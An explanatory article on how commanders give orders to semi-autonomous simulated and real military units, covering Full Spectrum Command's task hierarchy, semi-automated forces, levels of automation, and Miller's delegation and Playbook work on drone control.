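# Commanding semi-autonomous units: high-level orders, direct control and human judgement in tactical simulations

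## What it means to command semi-autonomous units

A semi-autonomous unit decides for itself how to carry out an order, within limits set by a human commander, who is responsible for the result. The unit can be a simulated soldier, a group of simulated soldiers, or a simulated or real vehicle. Military training simulations and strategy games use such units, and armed forces now plan around real ones, namely drones and ground robots. Simulation engineers, game developers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about how to command these units. Much of their work concerns how much of an order a commander should spell out and how much to leave to the unit.

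Full Spectrum Command, a training game delivered to the US Army in 2003, is a typical case. The player is a captain who orders a platoon of simulated soldiers to clear a building, which means entering it and searching it until no enemy is left. The captain chooses only the platoon and the building, and the software decides how to carry out the order, including which soldiers enter which room. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the steps. One squad guards the outside of the building while the others form an assault force. The assault force clears one floor at a time, with small teams taking a room each. Inside a room, every soldier gets his own movement orders, ending at a spot from which he can dominate the space. A team that has finished its room is free to take another on the same floor.

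The names of army units come up throughout the subject. These are the sizes in the game, which follow those of US light infantry.

| Unit | Approximate size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Fire team | 4 soldiers | individual soldiers |
| Squad | 9 soldiers | two fire teams and a squad leader |
| Platoon | 30 to 50 soldiers | three to five squads |
| Company | 120 soldiers | three to five platoons and some attached elements |

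A captain commands the company. Above it stands the battalion, which groups several companies.

### The same order at three levels of detail

The captain could have given that order in more detail. Under direct control, the most detailed option, he would move each soldier himself, placing one to the left of the north door and another behind him, then directing them inside, to the right and into the corner. He could steer them, guiding every movement as it happens, or set waypoints, which are points on the map that the unit reaches on its own. With a less detailed order, he would tell the platoon to go in by the north door and start clearing the building on the ground floor, and the software would handle the individual rooms and soldiers. The least detailed order is the one he gave in the game, to clear the building.

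The two looser orders are cases of delegation, in which a unit receives a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, an essay on unmanned military vehicles, borrows the idea from the way people manage other people. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and the authority that goes with it, and she chooses how detailed her instructions are. Each act of delegation gives the subordinate a window of authority within which to act. The window can be narrow, for instance when the subordinate has to check in before using a particular resource. Miller argues that the wider the window, the less work the supervisor has to do.

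The comparison with human staff is useful but rests on assumptions about the subordinate. A lieutenant has had much the same training as the captain and can ask what the captain meant, while software has the task knowledge its programmers put in. Miller therefore requires that the subordinate know the domain well, that the two sides share a language for tasks and goals, and that the supervisor know the subordinate's limits. A supervisor who doubts the subordinate's abilities has to give more explicit instructions and watch more closely, or else not assign the task.

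The commander's job as a whole is called supervisory control. The commander sets tasks for automated units, watches the results and steps in when something goes wrong, without steering each action. The idea is older than the games. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied it to remotely operated undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. A computer could handle the arm for short stretches under restricted conditions, while a person monitored it, gave it new instructions or took over by hand. A supervisor may therefore use direct control at times, but the job is still supervisory because the unit can keep working without it.

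### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers have another set of terms for the human's role when a machine acts. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts without approval and nobody can stop it in time.

These labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. In Full Spectrum Command, the captain is in the loop for the choice of building, because no platoon starts on one without an order. He is on the loop for the assault, since he can send new orders while it runs. He is out of the loop for which simulated soldier takes which corner. Being on the loop also depends on what he can see, and the game shows him the fighting only from where his own character stands, which is sometimes far away.

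Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation offer a finer scale. At level one the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is roughly "in the loop". At level six it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, which is close to "on the loop". At level ten the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and it also decides whether to tell the human anything.

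In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the job into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A reconnaissance drone might gather pictures with almost no human help while a person makes every decision that follows from them. In the clear-building order, a human makes the top-level decision and nearly everything below it is automated. By contrast, a single ladder gives the whole job one level and suggests that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The levels work better as a way of describing a design than as a measure of how good it is.

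### Semi-automated forces, strategy games and a new institute

The practice of commanding such units at scale began as a way to save money. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began SIMNET, a network of tank simulators in which real crews could fight on a shared virtual battlefield. Crews in training need an enemy and neighbouring units. Ceranowicz (1994), in *Modular Semi-Automated Forces*, explains that filling the battlefield with crewed simulators would have been far too expensive. Developers turned instead to semi-automated forces, computer-controlled vehicles that one operator runs in large numbers through supervisory control.

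Duncan Miller (2015) reports in *SIMNET and Beyond* that four experienced controllers could manage a simulated Soviet motorised rifle regiment of 120 tanks and 330 armoured carriers and fighting vehicles, or more than 110 vehicles each. The units planned their own manoeuvres and reported back, and the controllers did not have to micromanage them constantly. Miller ran the group that built the software, so this is a developer's account rather than an experimental result. The regiment only had to behave credibly enough to train against, which is easier than winning.

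Programmers had to recompile the entire first version whenever they changed anything, according to AIAI's *ModSAF (Modular Semi-Automated Forces)*, a page from an artificial intelligence institute in Edinburgh. DARPA replaced it with ModSAF, which kept components such as terrain and force characteristics in separate modules. In his master's thesis, *Autonomous Agent Interactions in a Real-Time Simulation System*, US Army major McAndrews (1994) describes ModSAF as a "man-in-the-loop" design. He means that a person supplies the awareness and adaptation that the simulated vehicles lack, but doesn't necessarily approve each action. He also quotes a 1993 Defense Department survey, which found that operators had to control units at a low level through slow mouse-and-menu interfaces, limiting the size of the exercise one person could run.

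These operators were often not the commanders. Leibrecht, Meade and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of the Combat Vehicle Command and Control System*, tested new command equipment with twelve tank battalions at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Each battalion had eight tank simulators with real crews, which included the battalion commander and three company commanders. The rest of its vehicles were semi-automated. The commanders directed these vehicles, but test staff playing their subordinates worked the controls. The staff could interpret a vague order before turning it into commands, whereas Full Spectrum Command has nobody to do this.

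By about 2000 the simulated units included people on foot as well as vehicles, through an extension of ModSAF that Dumanoir, Kraus and Reece describe in *Dismounted Infantry Semi-Automated Forces (DISAF) 2000*. The operator's workstation had changed less. Marshall, Dunn-Roberts and Hughley, in *Development of a 2nd Generation Semi Automated Forces (SAF) Workstation*, describe the one in the Army's Close Combat Tactical Trainer, which had two 19-inch monitors, two radios, a keypad and a mouse. One screen showed a map from above, and the other showed the unit settings and the execution matrices, tables that lay out which unit does what in each phase. Attempts to automate tactical decisions had met with limited success, and the hard decisions generally went back to the operator. If a platoon commander in training made a request as simple-sounding as lining up his simulated vehicles along a ridge,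 the operator could barely do it, because the flat map did not show what the vehicles would be able to see.

Meanwhile, a much larger public was learning a similar job from commercial games. In a real-time strategy game such as Warcraft or Age of Empires, the player looks down on a map, gathers resources, produces units and sends them into battle. There are no turns, so the opponent does the same simultaneously. Van Lent and colleagues consider Full Spectrum Command closest to this genre, but with large differences. Its captain doesn't gather resources or produce units, and starts with the company the Army has assigned him, which may be under strength.

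Military and commercial simulation came together at the Institute for Creative Technologies, which the University of Southern California established in 1999 with Army funding to bring the skills of the film and game industries to Army training. In *25 Years of Wargaming at ICT*, Hill (2025), the institute's executive director, recalls that it started with virtual humans. A trainee lieutenant faced a curved screen more than nine metres wide and had to choose between continuing his mission and helping a child injured by one of his vehicles. Two games followed, Full Spectrum Warrior for squad leaders and Full Spectrum Command for company commanders. The institute built the second with Quicksilver Software, a commercial games company.

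### The commander's attention and the unit's judgement

Detailed orders use up the commander's attention. One person cannot steer 110 tanks, and a captain who is placing one soldier beside a door is not watching his other platoons. McAndrews writes that the more low-level behaviour the software handles, the more units one operator can run and still have them act realistically. ModSAF then offered missions only for single vehicles and platoons, so an operator who wanted a company to behave like a company had to order each platoon separately. McAndrews wrote a single company-level mission, "Occupy an Assembly Area", in which the software plans the route, scouts the area and positions the platoons.

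One order then replaced several. But the operator had handed over the choice of ground, a significant tactical judgement, to terrain routines that McAndrews calls simplistic. He offered the mission as a proof of concept for simulated vehicles, and it succeeded as one. It also shows that when an order is loose, someone else's judgement settles what the order leaves open, in this case the judgement of a programmer who had written the routines months earlier and had never seen the battle. Van Lent and colleagues also observed that as the software in games and simulations grows more sophisticated, a simulated soldier's actions can seem less and less connected to the player's orders.

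Better software has eased this tension without removing it. In *Formative Evaluation of an IUI for Supervisory Control of CGFs*, McAndrews, Taylor and Stensrud (2011) found that operators still needed a great deal of effort to keep computer-controlled forces supplied with tasks, and struggled to keep track of what the forces were doing.

The question now applies to real machines as well as simulated soldiers. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes an infantry company in 2028 whose platoons mix soldiers with autonomous ground vehicles carrying sensors, mortars and attack drones. The officer in charge is a company commander, as is the player in Full Spectrum Command. The scenario is invented, but one of the paper's two authors is a serving major general, and it gives a fair idea of what the Army expects of its captains.

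An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that people should exercise their judgement earlier, by building constraints and weightings into the system before a mission instead of intervening occasionally during it. These limits would hold throughout the mission and spare the commander's attention during the fighting. Setting them would still take work, if military simulators are any guide. Marshall and colleagues report that setting up a platoon exercise for semi-automated forces took between ten minutes and three hours, a company exercise up to three days, and a battalion exercise one to two weeks. These were simulated battles, so the staff could run the plan, see what went wrong and adjust it before anyone relied on it.

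## Full Spectrum Command: from the commander's order to the simulated soldier

The captain in Full Spectrum Command leads his company of about 120 soldiers in a virtual copy of McKenna, a site at Fort Benning, Georgia, where real company commanders practise urban combat. Van Lent and colleagues describe the enemy as insurgents and terrorists who wear no uniforms. Up to 80 enemies and civilians can be in the town at once, and a mission takes between thirty minutes and two hours.

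Full Spectrum Command limits the player to what his character could see and hear on the spot. When the Army released it, the military news site StrategyPage pointed out that earlier wargames for company commanders had given the player a map. The player can ask his officers, his sergeants and local civilians for advice. He can also walk closer to the fighting for a better look, but if his character dies, the mission fails at once. He can watch the battle from above only in the after-action review.

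The restricted view makes the game harder in a way that suits its purpose, because a captain who cannot see most of his soldiers has to work out what is happening from glimpses and radio reports. Van Lent and colleagues consider situation awareness, the commander's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, an important part of the job. It includes recognising when the company has achieved its objective and when it no longer can.

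### Planning the mission

A mission begins with the operation order, which sets out the goal and the details. The captain reads it, decides how to organise his soldiers and writes his plan as an execution matrix, with a row for each platoon and a column for each phase. Each cell holds one task, such as clearing a building, moving to a checkpoint or giving supporting fire. Van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues, in *A Tactical and Strategic AI Interface for Real-Time Strategy Games*, also list breaching an obstacle, deploying smoke and assaulting the enemy in a given area.

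A small matrix might look like this. The places and the plan are invented, but the tasks are ones the game offers.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st platoon | Move to checkpoint north of the school | Supporting fire at the school | Supporting fire at the town hall |
| 2nd platoon | Move to checkpoint east of the school | Clear the school | No task |
| 3rd platoon | No task | Move to checkpoint near the town hall | Clear the town hall |

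The platoons also have to change phase at the right moment. In this plan, 2nd platoon should not enter the school before 1st platoon is in place to cover it. The captain can set a time for the change in advance, or he can use a go code, a key word sent over the radio. If he sets a time, he has to guess during planning how long the approach will take. A go code lets him wait until he knows 1st platoon has arrived, but it gives him one more thing to keep track of during the fighting.

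When the matrix is ready, the captain clicks a button marked "Execute" and the platoons set off.

### Changing the plan by radio

From then on the captain follows his platoons by eye where he can and otherwise by radio, which also connects him to his own superiors. If the plan no longer fits the situation, he issues a frago, or fragmentary order, which changes part of the plan and leaves the rest in force. For example, if 2nd platoon loses too many soldiers at the school to go on, the captain could send 3rd platoon to clear the school instead and leave 1st platoon's supporting fire unchanged.

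The captain cannot pick out one soldier and move him to a better window. The two 2004 papers on the game describe orders to platoons and control of the captain's own character, but no way to steer a subordinate soldier or set waypoints for him. An order to move to a checkpoint sets a destination for a whole platoon, not for one soldier.

This fits the captain's rank, as Van Lent and colleagues argue that a company commander should concentrate on his platoons because they are his immediate subordinates. The captain comes closest to finer control when organising his force. The game lets him create an additional platoon, so he could presumably put a few soldiers into a separate unit and give it its own row in the matrix. He would still choose the unit's task and leave each soldier's movements to the software.

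### Two layers of software

Two pieces of software turn a platoon's task into action. The Control AI handles reflexes and movement, mostly for individual soldiers. The Command AI handles platoons, squads and most of what fire teams do. It chooses tasks, assigns them and divides units to carry them out.

The developers separated the Command AI from the Control AI because of time limits. To look smooth, the game has to run its main loop at least 30 times a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each pass. The graphics, the player's input, the physics and the Control AI share that time, so the Control AI has to be fast and take a predictable amount of time on every pass. The Command AI runs in a separate thread, so it can spend longer on a decision without making the picture stutter.

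When an enemy shoots at a soldier, the simulation sends a message reporting the event to the Control AI. The Control AI checks whether the event calls for an immediate reaction and, if so, sends back an action such as taking cover or returning fire. Depending on the kind of event, it also passes the report to the Command AI, which determines what the soldier's unit should do. The soldier can take cover before the Command AI has determined the unit's response.

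The process is different when it starts with a soldier spotting an enemy. A line-of-sight calculation detects the sighting, the Command AI selects a shooter and a target, and the Control AI passes the action to the simulation. A statistical "combat calculator" then determines the result from the range, the weapon, the stance of both soldiers and the target's body armour. The captain does not approve individual shots, but he has ordered the task in which they occur, and that task comes with rules for firing.

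Most of the Control AI's time goes on finding routes. The map contains a navigation graph, a network of points joined by lines, and the developers built it so that a soldier who keeps to the lines never runs into an obstacle. The route-finding code needs no information about walls or trees at all. It uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method. For each point *n* that the search has reached, A* adds the distance travelled so far, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the distance still to go, *h(n)*, which is often a straight line to the destination:

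*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

A* always continues its search from the point with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. If one point is 12 metres along its route with an estimated 20 metres to go, and another is 15 metres along with an estimated 14 to go, the totals are 32 and 29, so the search continues from the second. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* finds the shortest route, although in a street under fire the shortest route is not always the safest.

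This method needs little computation while the game is running because most of the work happens beforehand. A program generated the graph, and the developers then spent a good deal of time correcting it by hand. Efficiency mattered because the game was meant for a single 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor, and its AI controlled up to 200 characters, enough for a full company plus the 80 enemies and civilians. Controlling these characters took 60% of the processor's time.

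### Clearing a building, step by step

The Command AI works from a hierarchy of tasks, with the platoon's tasks at the top and smaller ones below. Each task has these parts:

- preconditions, which have to hold before the task can start
- goal conditions, the state of affairs the task is meant to bring about
- abandonment conditions, under which the unit gives up
- child tasks, the smaller tasks that it can lead to
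- a piece of program code that splits the task and the unit, sends an action to the Control AI, or both.

A task starts when the captain's plan or a larger task calls for it and events in the game have satisfied its preconditions.

The order to clear a building then passes down, section by section, to individual soldiers. In this example, a platoon of 34, about the size that van Lent and colleagues give, is ordered to clear a three-floor building. The building and the exact split into squads are invented for illustration, but the task names and the kind of unit that receives each task come from the game.

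| Task | Who receives it | Soldiers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear-building | The platoon | 34 | The next two tasks |
| secure-building-perimeter | 1st squad | 9 | The squad guards the outside |
| assault-building | 2nd, 3rd and 4th squads | 25 | One clear-floor task for each floor |
| clear-floor (ground floor) | 2nd squad | 9 | One clear-room task for each room |
| clear-room | A fire team from 2nd squad | 4 | Movement orders for each soldier |

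The squads must also act in the right order. The three assault squads wait until 1st squad has secured the perimeter. Then 2nd squad enters the ground floor while 3rd and 4th squads, which are assigned the floors above, wait again. Once a soldier has his movement orders for a room, the Control AI finds his path, moves him from point to point along the graph and makes him react if someone shoots.

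With five rooms on every floor, that single entry in the captain's matrix becomes 21 tasks, counting the original, and more than 50 sets of movement orders. The programmers' rules for splitting tasks produced everything except the original task, which the captain chose.

These rules generally follow US Army doctrine. Van Lent and colleagues say the exceptions arose because the Army's experts could not agree on how to interpret the doctrine and because the schedule was tight. They add that a player watching the soldiers would not notice the differences. That is reassuring for a training game, but it also means that a captain could not tell from watching the soldiers exactly which procedure he had ordered.

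The procedure also contains no reasons for its steps. Squads secure the perimeter before the assault because the code puts the steps in that order, and the software does not represent why, which limits what the game can explain to a player afterwards. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a fire team whose procedure for entering a room always begins with throwing a grenade. The software cannot explain why the team throws it, because it has only the sequence. The missing reason could affect behaviour too. A human sergeant who knows what the grenade is for can leave it out when he hears children inside. A team that follows a fixed sequence would throw it anyway, unless a programmer had written a condition for that case.

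### Where the order can fail

An order can stall at an early step. If 1st squad never managed to secure the perimeter, the assault squads would presumably keep waiting. The captain's platoons report to him by radio, but the only report van Lent and colleagues describe in detail is the one a unit sends when it abandons its task. A captain who can't see the building might have to infer from the silence that something has gone wrong.

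When too many soldiers are dead or wounded, the unit becomes "combat ineffective". The Command AI stops the task, the survivors look for cover, and the captain gets a radio report that the unit has taken heavy casualties. He then has to decide whether to send another platoon by frago, go and look for himself and risk ending the mission, or conclude that the company can no longer succeed.

The developers wrote the conditions for abandoning a task into the task knowledge, so a captain who orders the task also accepts their rule for when the platoon gives up. A real captain might tell one platoon to hold a building even if it takes heavy losses and another to pull back at the first sign of trouble. The published descriptions of Full Spectrum Command mention no way to make that distinction.

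The simulation also limits what an order can achieve. Van Lent, Riedl and colleagues (2005), in *Increasing Replayability with Deliberative and Reactive Planning*, mention that the game did not simulate suppressing fire, which is fire meant to keep the enemy's heads down. The captain can order a platoon to give supporting fire, as 1st platoon does in the matrix above, but that fire could probably help only by hitting someone. A captain who planned the assault as he had learned to on a real range would be relying on an effect the game did not have.

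A mission can fail even when every unit does exactly what the captain ordered, because he chose the wrong building or sent the platoon in before its support was ready. The developers worried that players would blame the AI for failures that came from their own orders. The captain can find it hard to tell an AI mistake from a bad order, because he knows what he ordered and that the platoon has taken heavy casualties, but he can't see the 20 or so tasks in between until the mission is over.

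### Replacing the tactics, or the planner

Hand-written tasks are also hard to change. The developers found this when they had to rework the soldiers' behaviour to fit Singapore's doctrine for a new version of the game, funded by the Singapore Armed Forces. By 2004 the Institute for Creative Technologies was designing two interfaces to let researchers connect other AI systems to the game.

The tactical interface would replace most of the Command AI. An outside system would receive events from the game, such as a soldier spotting an enemy, and request details such as positions and ammunition. It would then choose actions for the fire teams, while the game's own software continued to move the individual soldiers. The captain would give the same orders as before, but the tactics would come from the outside system.

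Van Lent and colleagues planned to compare two systems in this role. One was Soar, a general-purpose architecture in which people write rules that specify when an action is appropriate and what it does. Soar had already controlled characters in ModSAF and in commercial shooting games. The other system, Simulation Based Tactics Mining from DSO National Laboratories in Singapore, generates new rules from existing ones using genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the rules, and reinforcement learning, which scores them by how well they work. Its rules had sometimes outperformed those of human experts.

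Tactics mining would therefore take over part of the experts' work as well as the programmers'. People would still have to decide what counts as a good result. The paper names mission time, enemy casualties and friendly casualties as measures, but not civilian casualties, although the game's towns contain civilians. A system that learned from those measures alone would learn to avoid harming civilians only if harming them slowed the mission or led to more friendly casualties.

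The strategic interface would take over far more of the captain's work, including most of what he does in planning and execution. A user would still choose the mission objective, and people could impose rules of engagement that the plan had to respect. An AI planner would then write the execution matrix, monitor the battle, issue the go codes and, if the plan failed, replace the matrix with a new one. Using such a planner on the player's own side would defeat the purpose of the game, which is to exercise a captain's judgement.

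The planner would also have faced the captain's difficulties. The most direct approach may offer the least cover. Nobody can know beforehand how long a platoon will take, and one platoon often cannot start until another has finished. The designers concluded that only monitoring could show when a task was complete, so the planner needed go codes as much as the captain did.

Both interfaces were unfinished in 2004. By the following year the team had connected a planner and Soar to the game, but used them to command the enemy, so the software took over planning from the human mission designer rather than from the captain. Until then the designer had written an execution matrix for the enemy in each mission, and the enemy could not adapt it. Van Lent and colleagues explain that a student who played a mission three or four times learned the enemy's script and could then win with choices that would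 generally be very poor but worked against that script.

The planner, called DPOCL, works backwards from a goal. In the team's example, three enemy units have to keep a base secure. The planner splits this goal into defending a central building and securing the perimeter, then splits the perimeter task into a patrol and an ambush. The unit defending the building has to be there first, so the planner adds a move. It then discards the general tasks and keeps each unit's specific tasks in order, in the same form as a plan that a captain writes by hand. The defenders' row in the matrix, for example, lists moving to the building and then defending it.

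Such a plan is certain to work only in a world without uncertainty, and the player's soldiers create a lot of it. When a plan fails, the planner needs a new one during the battle, which the team found difficult because of the computation required. They suggested preparing contingency plans in advance. A human captain whose plan fails can issue a frago without rewriting the whole matrix.

The team demonstrated a complete scenario in which DPOCL planned and Soar carried out the plan, but with a limited set of tasks. They had yet to compare Soar with the original AI, or the planner's range of plans with the range that human players and designers produced. Their 2005 account does not mention tactics mining.

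The captains' course at Fort Benning tried a different remedy for limited AI subordinates. It had used Full Spectrum Command since the test versions of 2002, and 54 captains took part in the Army's evaluation of the game, according to the U.S. Army Research Institute's *Training Small Unit Leaders and Teams*. Beal (2009) reports in *Exploring the Use of a Multiplayer Game to Train Infantry Company Commanders* that computer-controlled soldiers in the course's training games often behaved in predetermined ways, and that students could not exercise realistic command over them. This criticism covers the games as a group, not Full Spectrum Command specifically.

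The instructors turned to DARWARS Ambush, a multiplayer game in which people control nearly all the soldiers. In a trial with forty captains, ten played the enemy and thirty played the friendly force. The commander now had subordinates who could ask what he meant, but 29 captains had to play them so that one could command. In the earlier games, every student had commanded his own company.

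## Ways of stating an order to an automated subordinate

In Full Spectrum Command, a captain orders a platoon by naming a task and a place to do it. Officers who command people can also describe the result they want and leave the method open, rule something out, or explain what matters most if things go wrong. Christopher Miller distinguishes five kinds of delegation and gives the subordinate a specific duty under each.

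Suppose a commander has three reconnaissance drones and a convoy that has to cross a river in the morning. She needs to know whether the bridge is still usable. This table applies Miller's duties to that invented mission.

| Kind of delegation | Example order | What the drones must do | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether the bridge can carry the convoy | Achieve the goal by any means available | That they cannot achieve it |
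| Full or partial plan | Fly up the river, photograph the bridge from both sides and come back | Follow the plan, whatever comes of it | That they cannot follow it |
| Things to avoid | Do not fly over the village | Stay away from the village if possible | That they cannot avoid it |
| Things to include | Photograph the eastern ramp | Include the ramp if possible | That they cannot include it |
| Policy of priorities | Clear pictures matter most, then staying unseen, then speed | Choose whatever has the most value under the policy | Miller lists no report |

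If fog covered the river, drones given a plan would behave differently from drones given a goal. Flying up the river, photographing the fog and coming home would complete the plan. Drones with the goal would still have to try something else, such as waiting for the fog to lift, or tell the commander that they couldn't find out what she wanted to know.

A unit given a policy has no failure to report. It ranks its options by value, so it always has a best option, even when all of them are bad, and it never reaches a point at which it has failed to comply.

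A commander can combine these kinds of order, for instance by setting the goal, putting the village off limits and leaving the rest to the drones. By Miller's definitions, the captain in Full Spectrum Command mostly gives plans. Even "clear the building" is a plan, though a very loose one, because it names an action. If the captain could instead set the goal that nobody shoots from the building, the platoon might achieve it without going in.

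### A playbook that commander and software share

In 2002, each drone flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it, often by joystick. DARPA wanted one person to control five or more drones in a realistic simulation. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) used team sports as its model. In American football, the quarterback calls a play by name, and each player knows what it means and works out his own movements within it. For drones, a play is a named, pre-built group behaviour that a commander can order in one step.

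Their system, Playbook, starts from a task model. Like the task hierarchy in Full Spectrum Command, it breaks large tasks into smaller ones, but the commander can open this model and choose among the smaller tasks herself. A ground attack, for example, must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It can also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the model offers artillery, a decoy or a second attack. Some tasks have blanks to fill in, such as the destination. The commander's screen and the planning software both use this model, so "ground attack" refers to the same set of possibilities in both.

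The commander fills in as much of the model as she likes and hands the partial plan to a planner. The planner checks whether it can work with the aircraft, fuel and time available, and can then add the missing steps. It must keep everything the commander specified or report why no workable plan can include it, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board. The planner can also check the plan while she is working on it and grey out options that her earlier choices have made impossible.

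During the flight a third component, the event handler, adjusts the plan from moment to moment and passes instructions to the aircraft's control software. The work is divided this way because some details are pointless to plan in advance. Miller and colleagues give the example of a mission plan that sets an aircraft's wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a given hundredth of a second. Nobody can know the right setting until just before the aircraft needs it.

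### Planning an Airfield Denial mission

The team's prototype let a person on the ground plan missions for several simulated combat drones. It opened with three plays, one of which was Airfield Denial, a mission to stop the enemy from using an airfield. The task model already specified that the aircraft would have to fly in, attack and fly out, and that they might have to deal with air defences first. After selecting the play, the commander still had to provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, each of which she could mark on a map.

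She could then press "Finish Plan" and let the planner decide everything else, including which aircraft to send. Miller and colleagues write that a workable plan could require as few as five selections, presumably the play and the four points.

She could also specify the plan in more detail. If she opened the flight to the target, called "Ingress", the software showed her a template of open choices. She could have the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, limit their altitude on take-off or set the waypoints herself. Each choice led to smaller tasks with choices of their own, and she could stop at any point and leave the rest to the planner. How much she specified would depend on how much time she had, how delicate the mission was and how much she trusted the planner.

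Miller and colleagues suggest that a lieutenant colonel with many aircraft might have access only to the upper levels of the task model, while a captain would want to review even the lowest. A pilot in flight might have time only to tell an unmanned wingman to reconnoitre an area, which leaves the route and speed to the drone.

Miller points out that better planning software could reduce the number of selections further, but that would help the commander only if she were happy with the planner's choices. Some of the five selections are there because the designers often required a person to specify certain things, such as the target, even when the software might have been able to decide them.

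The prototype supported plans and things to include. Miller thought that supporting prohibitions would need only modest changes, while supporting goals would need a different task model, because the existing one listed actions and left their purposes implicit. A commander could order an Airfield Denial mission but could not ask for the airfield to be destroyed by whatever means worked. The tasks in Full Spectrum Command had a similar gap.

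Miller described the work in 2005 as a proof of concept that nobody had yet tested rigorously with human operators, although experiments with plays in a simulated robot game were under way. The figure of five selections therefore describes the interface and doesn't show whether commanders who used it got better missions.

### Turning priorities into numbers

A policy is useful when the commander cannot foresee the situation well enough to set a goal or a plan. Miller's team built one for battlefield communications, where units request more data than the network can carry. The commander writes rules that give each kind of request an importance between 0 and 1. A request for weather information might get 0.2, but 0.8 if it comes from a reconnaissance task and is for a particular satellite's data for a particular division. The software usually checks the most specific rules first and applies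 the first one that matches.

The commander's superiors may have policies too. Suppose a captain gives a request a value of 0.7 and his battalion commander gives it 0.5. If the battalion commander's figure is a ceiling, the request gets 0.5. If it is a floor, the request keeps the captain's 0.7. If the software averages the two, the request gets 0.6. Somebody has to choose which rule applies, and the choice can determine whose message gets through.

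A policy can also score possible actions. Each rule that would apply to an action adds or subtracts points, and the subordinate takes the action with the highest total. In the bridge mission, the commander might start by assigning 10 points for clear pictures, 3 for returning by six o'clock and minus 5 if the enemy notices the drones. Then, worried about time and secrecy, she raises the reward for punctuality to 12 and the penalty for being noticed to 15, but leaves clear pictures at 10.

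| Route | Clear pictures? | Back by six? | Noticed? | First policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low along the river | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 + 3 − 5 = 8 | 10 + 12 − 15 = 7 |
| Behind the hills | Yes | No | No | 10 | 10 |
| Very high | No | Yes | No | 3 | 12 |

Under the first policy, the drones take the route behind the hills and come back late with good pictures. Under the revised policy, they fly very high and return on time and unseen, but their pictures don't show whether the bridge is standing. Nobody wanted that result, although both changes were reasonable on their own. The drones report no problem, since they have followed the policy perfectly.

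The commander could prevent this by requiring the plan to provide clear pictures and using the policy only to choose among routes that do so. This would rule out the very high route, and the route behind the hills would rank first again. If no route could provide clear pictures, the drones would have to report that to her. Miller says more specific instructions usually, though not always, get a commander closer to the result she wants. He would reserve policies for unexpected situations, but those are also where she is least likely to have tested her numbers. The Breaking Defense proposal to build weightings into a system before a mission would face the same difficulty.

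### Orders drawn on a map

Officers often draw an order on a map, typically using symbols for units, arrows for their movements, and phase lines, which are lines across the ground that control how far a unit goes and when. In Miller's terms, a phase line can be both something to include, because the unit has to reach it, and something to avoid, because the unit must not cross it without permission.

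Human subordinates can read such a sketch directly. Expert programmers have to translate it into instructions for robots, which takes minutes to hours, according to Aldridge, Errico and colleagues in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. The researchers are developing PETAAR, a set of tools that would turn the sketch into a plan robots can execute.

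They tested an early part of it in a pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point, with four simulated robots and 22 participants (cadets, other Army personnel and civilians). Each participant had to move the robots across a flat field in a wedge formation. At each of three phase lines, the participant radioed a superior, played by a researcher, and waited for permission to continue.

Everyone did two versions of the mission, and half the group started with each. In one version, participants set twelve waypoints, one for each robot at each phase line, and had to arrange the wedge themselves. In the other, they set one waypoint per phase line for the whole team, and the robots kept the formation.

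With separate waypoints, participants scored an average of 9.45 out of 12 for formation, and four of them had robots collide. With team waypoints everyone scored 12, but only because the software kept the wedge. To measure situation awareness, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question every 30 seconds, such as whether there were five robots on the team. Participants answered 93% correctly with team waypoints and 88% with separate ones. The difference was statistically significant but small. A four-minute mission leaves time for about eight questions, so the gap is less than half a question per person.

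Aldridge and colleagues had expected the team waypoints to reduce mental workload, but they found no significant difference in workload, completion time or ratings of the interface. They suspect that the mission was too simple to show a difference between the two versions, which seems plausible, since it was a straight walk across an empty field. They had also calculated that they needed 36 participants.

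The study does not really compare phase lines with waypoints, because participants worked from the same sketch in both versions and turned its phase lines into waypoints by hand. The version with team waypoints also used different planning software and had participants plan the whole route before the robots moved. Any of these differences could have helped them keep track of the situation. The result gives some support for ordering a team as a whole when its members can coordinate themselves, but it doesn't show how well robots would follow a drawn order.

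### Order languages for simulations

Simulation engineers have tried to do without human go-betweens, such as the staff in the Fort Knox tests, by writing orders in a formal language that software can process directly. According to Hieb and Schade (2007), orders and reports in one such language, Battle Management Language (BML), must be unambiguous enough for automatic processing yet expressive enough to convey the commander's goals and concept of the operation.

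Orders to automated subordinates are usually based on the military five Ws, which state who does what, where, when and why. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) show in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* that these are still too ambiguous for a computer. For example, 1st platoon's entry in the sample matrix for Full Spectrum Command, "supporting fire at the school", could mean that the platoon should be at the school or that it should shoot at the school. A sergeant would know which, but software needs the platoon's position and its target stated separately.

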